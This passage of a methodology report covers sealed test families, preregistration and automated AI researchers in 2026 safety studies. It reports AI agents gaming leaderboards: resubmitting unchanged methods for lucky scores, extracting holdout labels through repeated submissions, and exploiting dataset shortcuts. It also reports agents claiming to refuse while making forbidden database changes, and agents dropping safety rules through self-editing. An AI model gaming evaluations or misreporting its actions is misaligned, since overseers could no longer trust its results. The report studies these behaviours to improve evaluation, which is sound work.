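The cascade met the criterion. The team then froze the design, the corrections to Jev's and the reviewers' probabilities, and seven primary tests, and only afterwards generated the windows for round 4, which opened family C. The final test was stricter than the criterion in round 3, which had required only a score within 0.03 of the reviewer's. The team resampled the windows 10,000 times and required the drop from the reviewer's score to stay below 0.03 in nearly all of the resamples, with an allowance for running several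 tests.

| Round and family | Stage | Reviewer alone | Cascade | Windows accepted | Accepted verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2, reference | Design | 0.706 | 0.699 | 32% | 83% |
| 2, family A | Design | 0.697 | 0.717 | 21% | 91% |
| 3, reference | Fixed criterion | 0.710 | 0.713 | 30.5% | 80% |
| 3, family B | Fixed criterion | 0.732 | 0.736 | 33.5% | 84% |
| 4, reference | Final test | 0.735 | 0.745 | 34.5% | 84% |
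| 4, family C | Final test | 0.549 | 0.565 | 38% | 58% |

The cascade passed both final tests. On family C, the 95% interval for its difference from the reviewer was 0.003 to 0.033, so it was, if anything, slightly better. It also handled 76 of that family's 200 windows without the reviewer.

The rule cascade failed all four of its tests. Over the four sets in rounds 2 and 3, it had beaten the rule tree by an average of 0.047 and Jev by 0.049. On the fresh sets in round 4, it scored 0.001 below the rule tree and 0.035 below Jev. It failed mainly because Jev labelled 13 of the 50 bursts in the reference set benign, and the cascade accepted those labels without a further check. The cascade recognised 52% of the bursts, compared with 78% for the rule tree alone. If the team had stopped after round 3, it would have had two successful cascades to report.

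### Failures on new mechanisms

In round 3, the team had already found another change that helped only on familiar events. They had added physical checks to the rule tree, including one that reports an attack whenever a pump departs from its expected performance. The checks raised the rule tree's macro-F1 from 0.602 to 0.707 on the reference family. On family B, however, the pump check classified every worn pump as an attack, whereas the original tree had classified 83% of them correctly, and macro-F1 fell from 0.641 to 0.629. Testing on more reference windows would not have revealed this failure, because the reference family contained no worn pumps.

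Jev failed four of the five primary tests in round 3. The team had hoped it would beat the rule tree, with and without the extra checks, on both families.

Even the successful cascade did worse on family C than its macro-F1 suggests. Of the 76 verdicts it accepted, 32 were wrong, and 21 of those 32 windows contained attacks. Macro-F1 didn't fall, because the reviewer alone would have called 16 of the 21 benign anyway. It would have judged the other five to be an attack or a physical fault, either of which should make someone investigate. The cascade therefore reduced the number of attacks flagged in this way from 20 to 15 out of 50. With a second reviewer, deepseek-v4-pro, the number fell from 30 to 23.

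A water company would probably care more about those attacks than about an average over four causes, but none of the primary tests measured them. Mu and colleagues report the numbers and suggest accepting a benign verdict only if Jev also gives a low probability of attack. That may well help, but family C prompted the suggestion, so the team would need another new family to confirm it.

### Rounds 5 and 6: family C in other networks

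In the last two rounds, the team moved the cascade to two other public model networks, Net3 and Net1. They recalculated properties of each network, such as the normal range of its readings, but changed nothing they had fitted or chosen on C-Town. Both rounds reused the reference family and family C.

On Net3, the cascade passed on the reference family. On family C, its loss was only 0.007 and the whole 95% interval lay within the permitted 0.03, but the p-value of 0.0117 was above the limit of 0.0083, which was corrected for eight planned tests, so the team reported the test as not met. Jev also scored significantly lower than it needed to in both comparisons with the classifier from C-Town, trailing it by 0.130 and 0.112.

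On Net1 the cascade passed both tests, but the reviewer was such a poor standard there that a cascade can match it and still be of little use. On the reference family, the reviewer scored 0.512 by itself, while the rule tree scored 0.668. The rule tree recognised 92% of the bursts, and neither reviewer recognised more than 2%. Jev beat the classifier on family C but lost to it on the reference family.

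Round 5 originally included four more tests, on Net1, which the team excluded from the analysis. The correction for multiple tests ranks the p-values and sets a limit for each rank. The limits published for the four Net3 tests belong to ranks 1, 3, 7 and 8 out of eight, which suggests that someone had run the excluded tests and obtained p-values for them. Round 6 used a version of Net1 in which the team had adjusted the timing of water demand. The team states that, before it froze round 6, neither Jev nor a language model had answered any window on that round's network, but this may refer only to the adjusted version. If the team had already seen results from Net1, the network was less new in round 6 than it appears.

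### What remained new in each round

| Round | Network | Unseen family | What was new in its test set | Primary tests met |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | C-Town | A | Mechanisms and windows | 1 of 4 |
| 2 | C-Town | A | Windows | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | C-Town | B | Mechanisms and windows | 1 of 5 |
| 4 | C-Town | C | Mechanisms and windows | 3 of 7 |
| 5 | Net3 | C | Network and windows | 1 of 4 |
| 6 | Net1 | C | Network and windows | 3 of 4 |

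The table leaves out the 14 comparisons with language models and the four excluded tests.

Reusing family C did less harm than reusing family A could have done. The team froze the cascade before opening family C and didn't change it afterwards, so family C couldn't have influenced its design. Rounds 5 and 6 therefore fairly test whether the cascade works on another network, but they add no evidence about new mechanisms. Earlier results could still have influenced the choice of tests, and the rule cascade, which had failed in round 4, was no longer among the primary tests.

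The seal covered results and windows but not the team's ideas, because the same team wrote the simulated events, the checks, the rule tree and Jev's question. A team that invents a worn pump as a test event may have pump wear in mind when it writes the checks. Mu and colleagues say that no design step had access to family C, but that claim covers only the data. Having an outside group invent the events would have given stronger protection.

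Freezing Jev is also harder than freezing a rule tree. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), an audit of 28 early papers on Jev and similar models, notes that Jev doesn't always repeat its answers and cites a study in which up to 1.33% of decisions changed between identical runs. That variation is small compared with the differences that matter here, but the developer could also change a hosted model without changing its name.

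HydroJEV is nevertheless stricter than most of that early work. Tang and Zheng found that researchers had chosen a design, measure or threshold after seeing test results in at least seven of the 27 papers that evaluated a model. They recommend freezing a cascade's threshold and testing it on a new kind of task or with a different fallback model. HydroJEV froze its whole cascade, then tested it on a new family and two new networks.

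### How much a few families can prove

Suppose there is a large population of attack families and a defence fails on a share f of them. A family drawn at random has a probability of 1 − f of being one that the defence passes. The probability that it passes K independently drawn families is (1 − f)^K. The 95% upper bound on f is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

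If f were any higher, a run of K passes would happen less than 5% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect, with patients in place of attack families.

| Families tested, all passed | 95% upper bound on the share of families that defeat the defence |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95% |
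| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The team tested HydroJEV's cascade on one new family, C, after the freeze, so the bound is 95%. Family B arguably counts too, since the team fixed the criterion before the reviewer answered and kept the design afterwards. Including it lowers the bound to 78%. Family A can't count, because the team designed the cascade on it. If the extra missed attacks make family C a failure, counting B and C gives one pass in two families and a bound of 97%.

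The 200 windows from family C together count as only one draw from the population of families. To show with 95% confidence that a defence fails on at most a tenth of families, a team would need to test it on 29 families and see no failures. Few research groups could produce that many distinct attack mechanisms, let alone keep them sealed.

Even these weak bounds hold only if the families are independent random draws, which is doubtful here. All three were invented by one team with one simulator, and were judged by each method on much the same evidence. If families B and C were so alike that any defence which passed one would pass the other, passing both would be no stronger evidence than passing one, and the bound would rise from 78% back to 95%.

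The families aren't a random sample either, since nobody has a list of all possible mechanisms to draw from. The team made family C a look-alike family, so it may be harder than a typical one, which would make the bound too pessimistic. Other choices made the test easier. In the last two rounds, the simulator discarded any event that didn't trip a check, and on Net1 it needed 161 bursts to find 50 that did. The results therefore don't cover attacks that raise no alarm.

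Real attackers don't draw attack families at random. As the ASVspoof organisers warned, they will probably concentrate on whatever works best, even if that is only 5% of families.

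## Preregistration and frozen evaluation in recent AI studies

A team that keeps its own sealed family promises not to look at it early and not to change the detector or the claim after looking. Preregistration turns part of that promise into a dated record that other people can check. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) calls preregistration the most important protection against explaining results after the fact, but says it is almost absent from AI safety evaluation. *Readable Is Not Steerable* notes that workshops at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2020 and 2021 tried reviewing plans before anyone knew the results. In the 2026 studies in this section, researchers mostly wrote and enforced their own plans.

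### What the plan has to settle

In a usable plan, the team settles every choice that could change the conclusion: the claim, the sealed data, the model version, the threshold, the measure, the sample size, the exclusions and the analysis code. The team also writes down what it will conclude from each possible result.

One loose word can leave a plan undecided, as Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, found. Khurdi let language-model agents change records in a simulated company database and repeated each task up to 32 times. The aim was to learn whether an agent that does damage, meaning an irreversible change outside its task, does it on every run. If it does damage only on some runs, a single test run may look clean. The plan predicted that in models kept out of development, one run would miss the problem more than half the time. It asked for a "pooled" miss rate over the pairs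 of model and task that produced damage, and there were five such pairs:

| Model and task | Damaging runs | Chance that one run looks clean |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mistral-24B, service agreements | 12 of 16 | 0.250 |
| Mistral-24B, case reassignment | 10 of 16 | 0.375 |
| Mistral-24B, change needing approval | 4 of 16 | 0.750 |
| gpt-oss-120b, change needing approval | 12 of 32 | 0.625 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, change needing approval | 4 of 32 | 0.875 |

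The unweighted average of the last column is 0.575, which meets the prediction. Weighting each pair by its number of damaging runs gives 0.494, which does not. Khurdi reports both figures and admits that the frozen wording allows either. One line of code in the plan would have specified which average to use.

The plan also required at least eight damaging pairs before the miss rate could count as tested. The study found fewer, so Khurdi reports the rate as descriptive. Adding weaker models would probably have produced three more pairs, but Khurdi decided against it because that would have defeated the purpose of the minimum.

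### A specimen for the prompt detector

Here is a plan for the invented detector from the first section, with planted instructions as the sealed family:

| Item | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector flags more than 80% of documents with planted instructions and fewer than 1% of ordinary documents. The claim covers this family only. |
| Sealed data | 400 attacked documents, each from a different template, and 2,000 ordinary documents of similar kinds and lengths. A colleague outside the team holds the files. The plan lists their hashes. |
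| Model version | The classifier on layer 18, seed 7. The plan lists hashes of its weights and of the language model's weights. |
| Threshold | 0.731, the score that 0.4% of ordinary development documents exceed. |
| Measure | The share of each group that scores above 0.731. The team will also report the AUC, which has no effect on the verdict. |
| Sample size | All 2,400 documents, scored once, with no additions. |
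| Exclusions | None. If the program fails on a document, an attacked one counts as missed and an ordinary one as flagged. |
| Analysis code | One script, already run on development data. The plan lists its hash. |
| Conclusion | Supported: at least 334 attacked and at most 12 ordinary documents flagged. Refuted: at most 306 attacked or at least 29 ordinary documents flagged. Anything else: undecided. |

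The counts in the last row allow for chance. If the detector's true recall were exactly 80%, it would flag 334 or more of the 400 attacks less than 5% of the time, and the other limits work the same way. A detector with a true recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 0.4% would pass both parts about three times in four. The team would need more documents to improve those odds.

The threshold is stricter than the one in the first section, which flagged 1% of benign inputs. A detector tuned to exactly 1% would almost never show convincingly that its false-positive rate is below 1%.

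Because "undecided" is a possible outcome, the team cannot call 325 detections a near success. *Readable Is Not Steerable* fixed its verdicts in a similar way. One of its studies tried to build neural networks with internal "dials" that each change a single property of a simulated fluid, such as how its energy is spread between large and small swirls. The plan required two dials to work in at least four of five newly trained networks. They worked in three, which the plan called "partially supported". The author later noticed that another rule for finding one of the dials failed on different networks, so the two rules together would have found that dial in all five. The paper does not count this toward the verdict, because using both rules gives each network two attempts.

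### What a hash, a commit and a registry prove about timing

A team can publish the hash of its plan today and the plan itself next month. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that the plan hasn't changed. The hash doesn't reveal the plan in the meantime, unless the file is so short that someone could guess its contents and check the guess against the hash. A program can also use a hash to confirm that a sealed test file is intact without showing anyone the contents. But a hash doesn't show when it was computed, so if it first appears in the finished paper, the team could have computed it just before publication.

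Git, a program for tracking changes to files, saves each version of a project as a commit. Each commit's identifier is a hash of its files, its date and the previous commit's identifier. Changing an old commit therefore changes the identifiers of all later ones, so the chain fixes the order of commits within one history. But the date comes from the author's own computer, and an author can rebuild the entire history before publishing it, with the plan placed ahead of the results. Once someone else has a copy, they can detect any later rewriting by comparing the two histories.

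A public registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) stores the plan with a date that the researchers don't control, which proves that the plan existed by then. But the researchers could already have run the experiment, or registered several plans and cited the one that worked. Readers can rule out an early look at the data only if someone outside the team held it, as in the competitions, or if it didn't exist when the team registered the plan.

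Gringras registered the main study and a follow-up on OSF. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, marked their design with a git tag before they generated data with real models, but never posted it publicly. They therefore say their project was "not formally preregistered" and claim only that they specified some of their tests before the data for them were complete, which is a fair description of what a private commit can support.

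### Rules, code and encryption

Khurdi used four language models for development and sealed three others off from the test harness (the program that runs the tasks and records the results) until the final runs. Under the plan, if the harness is repaired in any way after a held-out model has run, that model no longer counts as held out, and the test must restart on a fresh model. The plan named a replacement in advance. This rule is strict but sensible, because a repair prompted by one model's failures can fit the harness to that model. The plan also classed tests of the most capable models as exploratory, so Khurdi left two Claude models out of the confirmatory figures even though they too were new to the harness.

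In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, the program that loads the data will not open a sealed set unless the frozen evaluation script is running and the named plan is committed and unmodified. A hash of every trained network was also committed before the data was opened. The loader's check guards against accidents and impulses but not fraud, because anyone who controls the code could delete it. The first of the paper's three studies had no such check and relied on a promise to use the test data only once.

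Chen and colleagues studied whether language models improve their answers when asked to review them, and whether a program can use a model's confidence to choose which revisions to accept. Their program encrypted the correct-or-incorrect labels for half of each benchmark's questions as it generated the data, and decrypted them only after the researchers had chosen a confidence threshold on the other half. They describe this as protection against their own temptation to peek. The encryption protected the choice of threshold but not the paper's main idea, which is that many apparent corrections occur because a program can read the second answer but couldn't read the first. That idea came from an initial set of 16 combinations of model and task, which Chen and colleagues treat as exploratory.

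Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, also froze their controls. They altered language models' activations to correct the models' decisions about when to use a software tool, and compared their chosen direction of change with 59 random ones of the same size. They recorded hashes of the random directions before opening the test data, so readers could check that they hadn't later replaced any that did too well. They ran each sealed test once. In all three models, the chosen direction did better than every random one, which would happen by chance one time in 60 for each model.

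| Study | What stayed sealed | What development shared with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Khurdi | Three language models | The same 20 tasks |
| *Readable Is Not Steerable* | Simulated fluid flows | The same simulator |
| Chen and colleagues | Labels for half of each benchmark | The same benchmarks |
| Li and Li | Test examples from one benchmark | The same benchmark and type of error |

None of these studies sealed an attack family. Khurdi tested new models on familiar tasks, and the other three mainly tested new examples from familiar sources. But the same locks would work equally well on an attack family. A loader could keep the planted instructions locked until the team had committed its plan, and Khurdi's rule would then disqualify the family as a confirmation test if anyone repaired the detector after seeing it fail.

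### Registered predictions that failed

Khurdi had hoped to show that agents commonly announce a refusal while making the forbidden change anyway. One Llama model had done this in 12 of 16 development runs. Khurdi's plan specified which result would demote the finding, which guarded against the temptation to headline the Llama figure. Two held-out models could test the finding, and their results met the criterion for demotion. gpt-oss-120b did damage in 12 runs and never claimed to refuse, while DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to refuse in one of its four damaging runs. Khurdi now presents the behaviour as specific to Llama models.

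So, Liu and Long (2026) registered the largest set of predictions for *Masked Erosion*, a study of agents that rewrite their own instructions and keep an edit only if it scores better on a batch of tasks. When several safety rules prevent the same harm, deleting one barely changes the score, so the agent can lose its spare protection unnoticed. Of the 177 predictions, 113 were right, 49 were wrong, 9 were partly right and 6 couldn't be scored. Of the 14 tests behind the paper's main claims, seven came out as predicted. Three others went in the predicted direction but fell short, two found a stronger effect than predicted, and two found that a safeguard worked less well than predicted.

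A success rate of 64% doesn't show how good the theory is, because a researcher can raise the rate by registering easy predictions. A prediction that could easily have failed is more informative. In one such test, So and colleagues used a simulator to predict how much a safety rule must lower task success before a strict statistical test would let the agent delete it. The predicted threshold was 0.20 for batches of 20 tasks, 0.09 for 40 and 0.03 for 120, so a larger test should let the agent remove rules that lower success by less. When the rule lowered success by 0.15, the agents kept their protection in all six runs with 20 tasks and lost it in all six with 40. The runs with 120 tasks also fit the prediction, but they reused tasks from a pool of 60, so they support its direction more than the exact threshold.

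So and colleagues also disclose that they froze three of the later sets of predictions after seeing related results. They still froze each set before running its test, but the predictions' success is less surprising.

### The case against preregistration

Some methodologists think preregistration gets too much credit, mainly because it can't fix a weak theory or a badly chosen test. If a team can't explain why its detector should recognise a new mechanism, one preregistered success is weak evidence that it will recognise the next one, and a failure is equally hard to interpret.

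In a 2026 study, Gringras registered a set of questions as a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Gringras then realised the questions tested factual knowledge about AI instead, and introduced a different set in an addendum.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tests a program that answers questions about UK building rules by searching stored documents. An attacker adds documents containing false values, such as a wrong stair width. An attack counts as successful if the program gives the false value, omits the right one and doesn't refuse to answer, so a program that refused every question would count as perfectly secure. The full defence met its registered criterion, but with its final checking layer switched on, the program refused 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions.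 That layer also lowered accuracy by up to 74 percentage points when no documents were poisoned. The thesis concludes that a low attack success rate means little unless it is reported with the refusal rate.

Preregistration makes a bad test harder to hide, though it was never meant to check whether a test is good. Gringras kept the mistaken questions as a non-safety control and reported 12,000 results on them. Li and Li had registered a limit on damage as a share of all decisions that were correct beforehand. For the one model that passed, the damage was 0 out of 211, but the method had acted on only six of those decisions, and six successes are compatible with a true failure rate of 39%. They report this weakness and keep the registered verdict, so readers can see how weak the evidence for the pass is. Outside review of the plan before the experiment could catch some of these faults while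 they are still easy to fix.

Preregistration is useful because readers of papers rarely know every analysis the researchers tried. For a reader who did, it might not matter when a hypothesis was written down, since the same data would support it to the same degree. Analysis choices can change a study's findings. Gringras lists 29 such choices in one study, where using a keyword rule instead of a language model to recognise refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Researchers can also publish the results of every reasonable analysis, and Gringras does some of this, with 18 combinations of choices in the main check and 384 in a wider one.

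Critics also object that fixed rules are arbitrary. Li and Li dropped one model before the intervention because it had 29 examples of a certain kind and the plan required 30. They later found that the model would have qualified under 56.7% of other random divisions of the data. The cut-off was arbitrary, but nobody chose it to exclude that model.

Hofman and colleagues have extended preregistration to predictive modelling, which Gringras cites as a sign that it is feasible in computational research. Machine learning researchers already use held-out test sets, but even a sealed test set isn't enough without a plan for which models to test on it. *Readable Is Not Steerable* predicted in its second study that adding a certain penalty during training would lower a correlation by at least 0.20 in each of two kinds of network. The plan required testing this on new networks trained from fresh random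 seeds. On the sealed data the drops were 0.338 and 0.149, so the prediction failed. Networks left over from the exploratory work would have passed on the same data, with a drop of 0.262 instead of 0.149 in the second kind. Nobody had opened the data early in either case, so the outcome depended on the plan's rule about which networks to test.

Preregistration is worth doing for a sealed family, mainly because it limits the choices that readers can't see. It doesn't improve the family or the theory behind the detector.

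### Reporting a deviation

In almost every study, something comes up that the team didn't foresee when it wrote the plan. A useful report of a deviation states what the plan required, what the team did instead, when it decided to make the change, and which results it had seen by then. Where possible, it also gives the result under both the original plan and the revised one.

Under Khurdi's plan, any pair of model and task was invalid and had to be rerun if more than 20% of its runs ended in errors. Two confirmatory pairs exceeded this limit, but Khurdi kept them. Dropping them would have raised the miss rate from 0.575 to 0.625, which would have favoured the paper's argument. Keeping them was therefore the cautious choice, though it departed from the plan, as Khurdi acknowledges in the paper.

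*Readable Is Not Steerable* has a dated table of deviations, each tied to a commit. Many are trivial, such as a crash while printing to the screen after the program had saved all its results. Two of the plans are still marked "DRAFT" because the author preferred not to edit them afterwards. In one successful network, a processing step had removed an unwanted offset. The author used exploratory data to check whether the network would have passed without that step, because using the sealed data would have meant opening them again.

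Fixing a fault before anyone opens the sealed data doesn't weaken the test, provided the fix is recorded. The thesis by He lists its amendments with dates, so readers can compare each one with the start of the experiments, and it separates a later batch of experiments from the registered one. A fix made after the data is opened is harmless only if it can't affect the scores.

A result should count as exploratory if the team changed the claim, model, threshold, measure or exclusions after seeing any sealed result. The same applies if the sample falls below the planned minimum, or if the plan allows two readings that lead to different verdicts. Gringras applies a stricter rule and labels one experiment exploratory throughout. Its design was frozen, but it tested an idea that came from the main results and used several of the same benchmarks. On entirely new data, that label would be too harsh,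 since most hypotheses come from earlier results.

Suppose the invented detector flags 318 of the 400 attacked documents, a result that counts as undecided under the specimen plan. The team reads the 82 misses and decides that in 30 of them the planted instruction is too vague to count as an attack. Without those 30, recall rises from 79.5% to 85.9%. But nobody has looked for vague instructions among the 318 detections, so the exclusion can only help the detector. It would be fairer for someone who doesn't know the scores to apply the same standard to all 400 documents. Even then, the registered verdict would remain "undecided" and the corrected figure would be exploratory, because the team wrote the standard after opening the held-out family.

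## Automated researchers and repeated use of the same tests

A preregistered test is convincing because the team opens the sealed data only once. Software agents that do research can test a method, read its score and revise the method hundreds of times in two days. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner let agents do this with public safety benchmarks while keeping one benchmark hidden from them.

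### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 training methods

The researchers chose ten bad behaviours of language models, such as deceiving users or obeying planted instructions. For each behaviour, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to train it out of a small open model. An agent read earlier research, wrote a training program and ran it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five visible benchmarks and posted the result to a leaderboard that all five agents could read. Each five-agent run lasted up to 48 hours, and the agents proposed 1,601 methods across the ten behaviours.

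The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this percentage across the visible benchmarks, which penalises uneven results. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps gives a geometric mean of 43%, and making no progress on one benchmark gives zero.

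The agents knew the names of the visible benchmarks but couldn't read the test examples. They knew that a hidden benchmark existed, but not which one. The table shows how much of the gap the winning methods closed on the visible benchmarks, and what the researchers withheld:

| Failure | Gap closed on visible benchmarks | Withheld benchmark | How it differed |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | MACHIAVELLI | Choices in text adventures |
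| Deception | 82% | DeceptionBench | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 79% | InjecAgent | Instructions planted in tool outputs |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | StrongREJECT | Another jailbreak family and grader |
| Social bias | 60% | Stories about two people | New format and occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Part of PrivaCI-Bench | A different regulation, the GDPR |
| Power seeking | 41% | Part of MACHIAVELLI | Different games |
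| Hallucination | 40% | SummEdits | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | SciQ | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | SYCON-Bench | Repeated pressure from the user |

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark. The researchers chart these gains without printing the figures, but they give figures for a smaller experiment in which the agents could optimise only one benchmark.

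### A narrow method that passed the withheld test

In that experiment, a team of agents worked on prompt injection and saw scores from Open-Prompt-Injection alone. The researchers then tested its winning method on the other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Visible to the agents? | Gap closed |
|---|---|---:|
| Open-Prompt-Injection | Yes | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | No | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | No | 2.0% |
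| InjecAgent | No | 69.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the Tensor Trust results that the method had learnt something specific to one benchmark. But on InjecAgent, the benchmark they withheld in the main study, the method did almost as well as on the benchmark it was built for. A team that optimised on Open-Prompt-Injection and used only InjecAgent for confirmation would have reported an excellent result and missed the failure on Tensor Trust. So a good score on one withheld benchmark may be weak evidence of how a method will do on another.

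The researchers repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, using three teams of eight agents, each with one visible benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. When the researchers tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks the team hadn't optimised for, the average score stayed within 0.03 of the untrained model's. So it seems to matter a good deal that the main study used several visible benchmarks, though the researchers didn't test how many are enough.

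### What the withheld benchmark could test

The researchers chose withheld benchmarks that test the same mechanism as the visible ones. They explain that a model may lie because someone pressures it or because someone tells it to lie, and that fixing one kind of lying may not fix the other. Since the agents had worked on lying under pressure, the withheld benchmark also had to test lying under pressure, but with different material.

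This is a sensible way to test whether a method has merely fitted the visible benchmarks. By this report's definitions, though, most of the withheld benchmarks are new datasets from a known family. Those for power seeking and privacy are only separate parts of a benchmark that the agents could optimise. StrongREJECT comes closest to a sealed family because it contains a kind of jailbreak that the visible benchmarks lack.

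The withheld benchmarks are also public. Before each run, four other agents surveyed the research on the failure, including its standard datasets and benchmarks, so the survey may well have described the withheld one. File permissions kept the agents from opening the test data but didn't stop them from reading about it.

The withheld scores also influenced which methods the researchers called strongest. To choose a method for the later tests, they took the leading methods on each leaderboard, usually the top three, and picked the one with the highest withheld score. They acknowledge that this makes the withheld benchmark a validation set for that choice. This problem doesn't affect their claim that all ten methods improved on the withheld benchmark, because for that claim they used the method with the highest visible score.

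The tests on larger models don't entirely avoid selection bias. The researchers applied each chosen method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and found that the gains persisted, but they measured those gains on the same withheld benchmark that had helped them choose the method. The bias is probably small. If three methods are equally good, the best of their three scores is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high, or about 3 percentage points on a benchmark of 200 examples. But a method that happens to suit the withheld benchmark may keep that advantage on a larger model.

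### Audits that nobody used for selection

The cleanest test in the main study is Petri, an auditing tool, because the agents never received its scores and the researchers didn't use them to choose methods. In Petri, one language model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most harmful. The chosen methods beat the untrained model on almost every failure and conversation length.

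For two failures, the researchers also audited methods from lower down the leaderboard. These are the average scores from 100 three-turn audits of each:

| Place on the visible leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About halfway | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from climbing to the middle of the leaderboard. On deception, the winner did no better than the method halfway up, although its visible score was higher. Chen and colleagues suggest that the methods may have already learned all they could from the visible benchmarks, that such small models may have little room left to improve, or that the gains may continue too slowly to detect with four methods. Luck probably contributes too, since the winner was chosen for having the best of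 roughly 150 noisy scores. The winner wasn't clearly worse than the middle method, so the extra searching seems to have wasted effort more than it did harm.

A later experiment used Petri itself as the visible score. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The researchers picked that attempt by its Petri score, so the 65% counts as a visible result.

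### The comparison with human researchers

Twenty-eight researchers with AI safety experience proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. On all seven, the best agent method closed more of the visible gap than the best human method. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

The humans submitted a written idea and never saw a score, while the agents tested many methods and built on whatever worked. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average over several runs, while the average human proposal closed 20%. These figures compare the best of many agent attempts with the average human attempt. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

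Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. The result still shows that agents with feedback can search cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour that the team paid people. Letting the human researchers revise their methods against the same leaderboard would show how much of the agents' lead came from feedback.

### An earlier study with unlimited submissions

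In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had given agents a different problem. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. As a stand-in for this, a small language model labels examples, often wrongly, and a larger model has to learn from those labels. The researchers measured the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

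PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score if trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its weak teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have if every label had been right.

The agents developed their methods on a dataset in which the model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

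Both figures come from test examples the models hadn't trained on, some from different datasets. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues accept that this turned the test set into a validation set, so the 0.97 is a development score.

The researchers then tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and programming datasets, changing only the hyperparameters. The best-scoring method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the larger model's first guesses, which were much worse for code. Another method, with a PGR of 0.78 in development, gained only half a point, which was within the noise, when they tried it on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.0.

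The mathematics and programming data weren't completely fresh. The researchers had moved them out of development because agents kept finding ways to score well without solving the intended problem. In mathematics, the most common answer to a question was often correct. In programming, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models tended to be right. Some of these shortcuts also worked on the test data from different sources, so changing the source didn't expose them.

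### Lucky repeats and stolen labels

Some agents also exploited the scoring. In the April study, an agent could train a model with many random seeds, keep the one that scored best by chance, use it to train the next generation, and repeat. In the August study, the researchers found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score. One agent reasoned that because its method's quality was fixed, it was rational to keep resubmitting it for another chance at a high score.

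It was right about the arithmetic. Suppose scores for one unchanged model vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten submissions will average about 3 points too high, and the best of 50 about 4.5, more than enough to overtake a slightly better method that an honest agent submitted once. Rescoring the leading methods and ranking them only by the new scores would remove this advantage. In the August study, one lucky repeat reached the top three of its leaderboard, but no winner came from an attempt the researchers had identified as cheating.

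Agents in the April study used the score more directly, to extract the labels of the five examples they were least sure about. They submitted a set of predictions, changed one and submitted again. Each label had only two possible values, so if the score rose, the new prediction was correct.

Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents simply planned their submissions more carefully.

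### A holdout that reveals very little

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* presents an algorithm called Thresholdout that can answer many questions about a held-out test set while revealing little about it. The team can inspect its training set freely, but only a program can read the holdout. Before starting, the team chooses a threshold T, a noise rate σ and a budget B.

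Suppose that T is 0.05, σ is 0.002, B is 5, and the team asks for the accuracy of a new detector. The program does the following:

1. It calculates the detector's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout.
2. It adds random noise to the threshold and checks whether the two accuracies differ by more than that.
3. If they don't, it returns the training accuracy. With 0.86 on the training set and 0.85 on the holdout, the team would almost certainly get 0.86 and learn only that the two are close.
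4. If they do, the detector has probably overfitted. With 0.95 and 0.81, the program returns the holdout accuracy plus a little new noise, perhaps 0.812, and reduces the budget by one.
5. Once the budget is used up, the program stops answering.

Questions don't count against the limit as long as the two accuracies agree, so a careful team can ask a great many. The label trick also stops working, because changing one prediction in a holdout of n examples moves the accuracy by only 1/n, which is far less than the noise if n is large.

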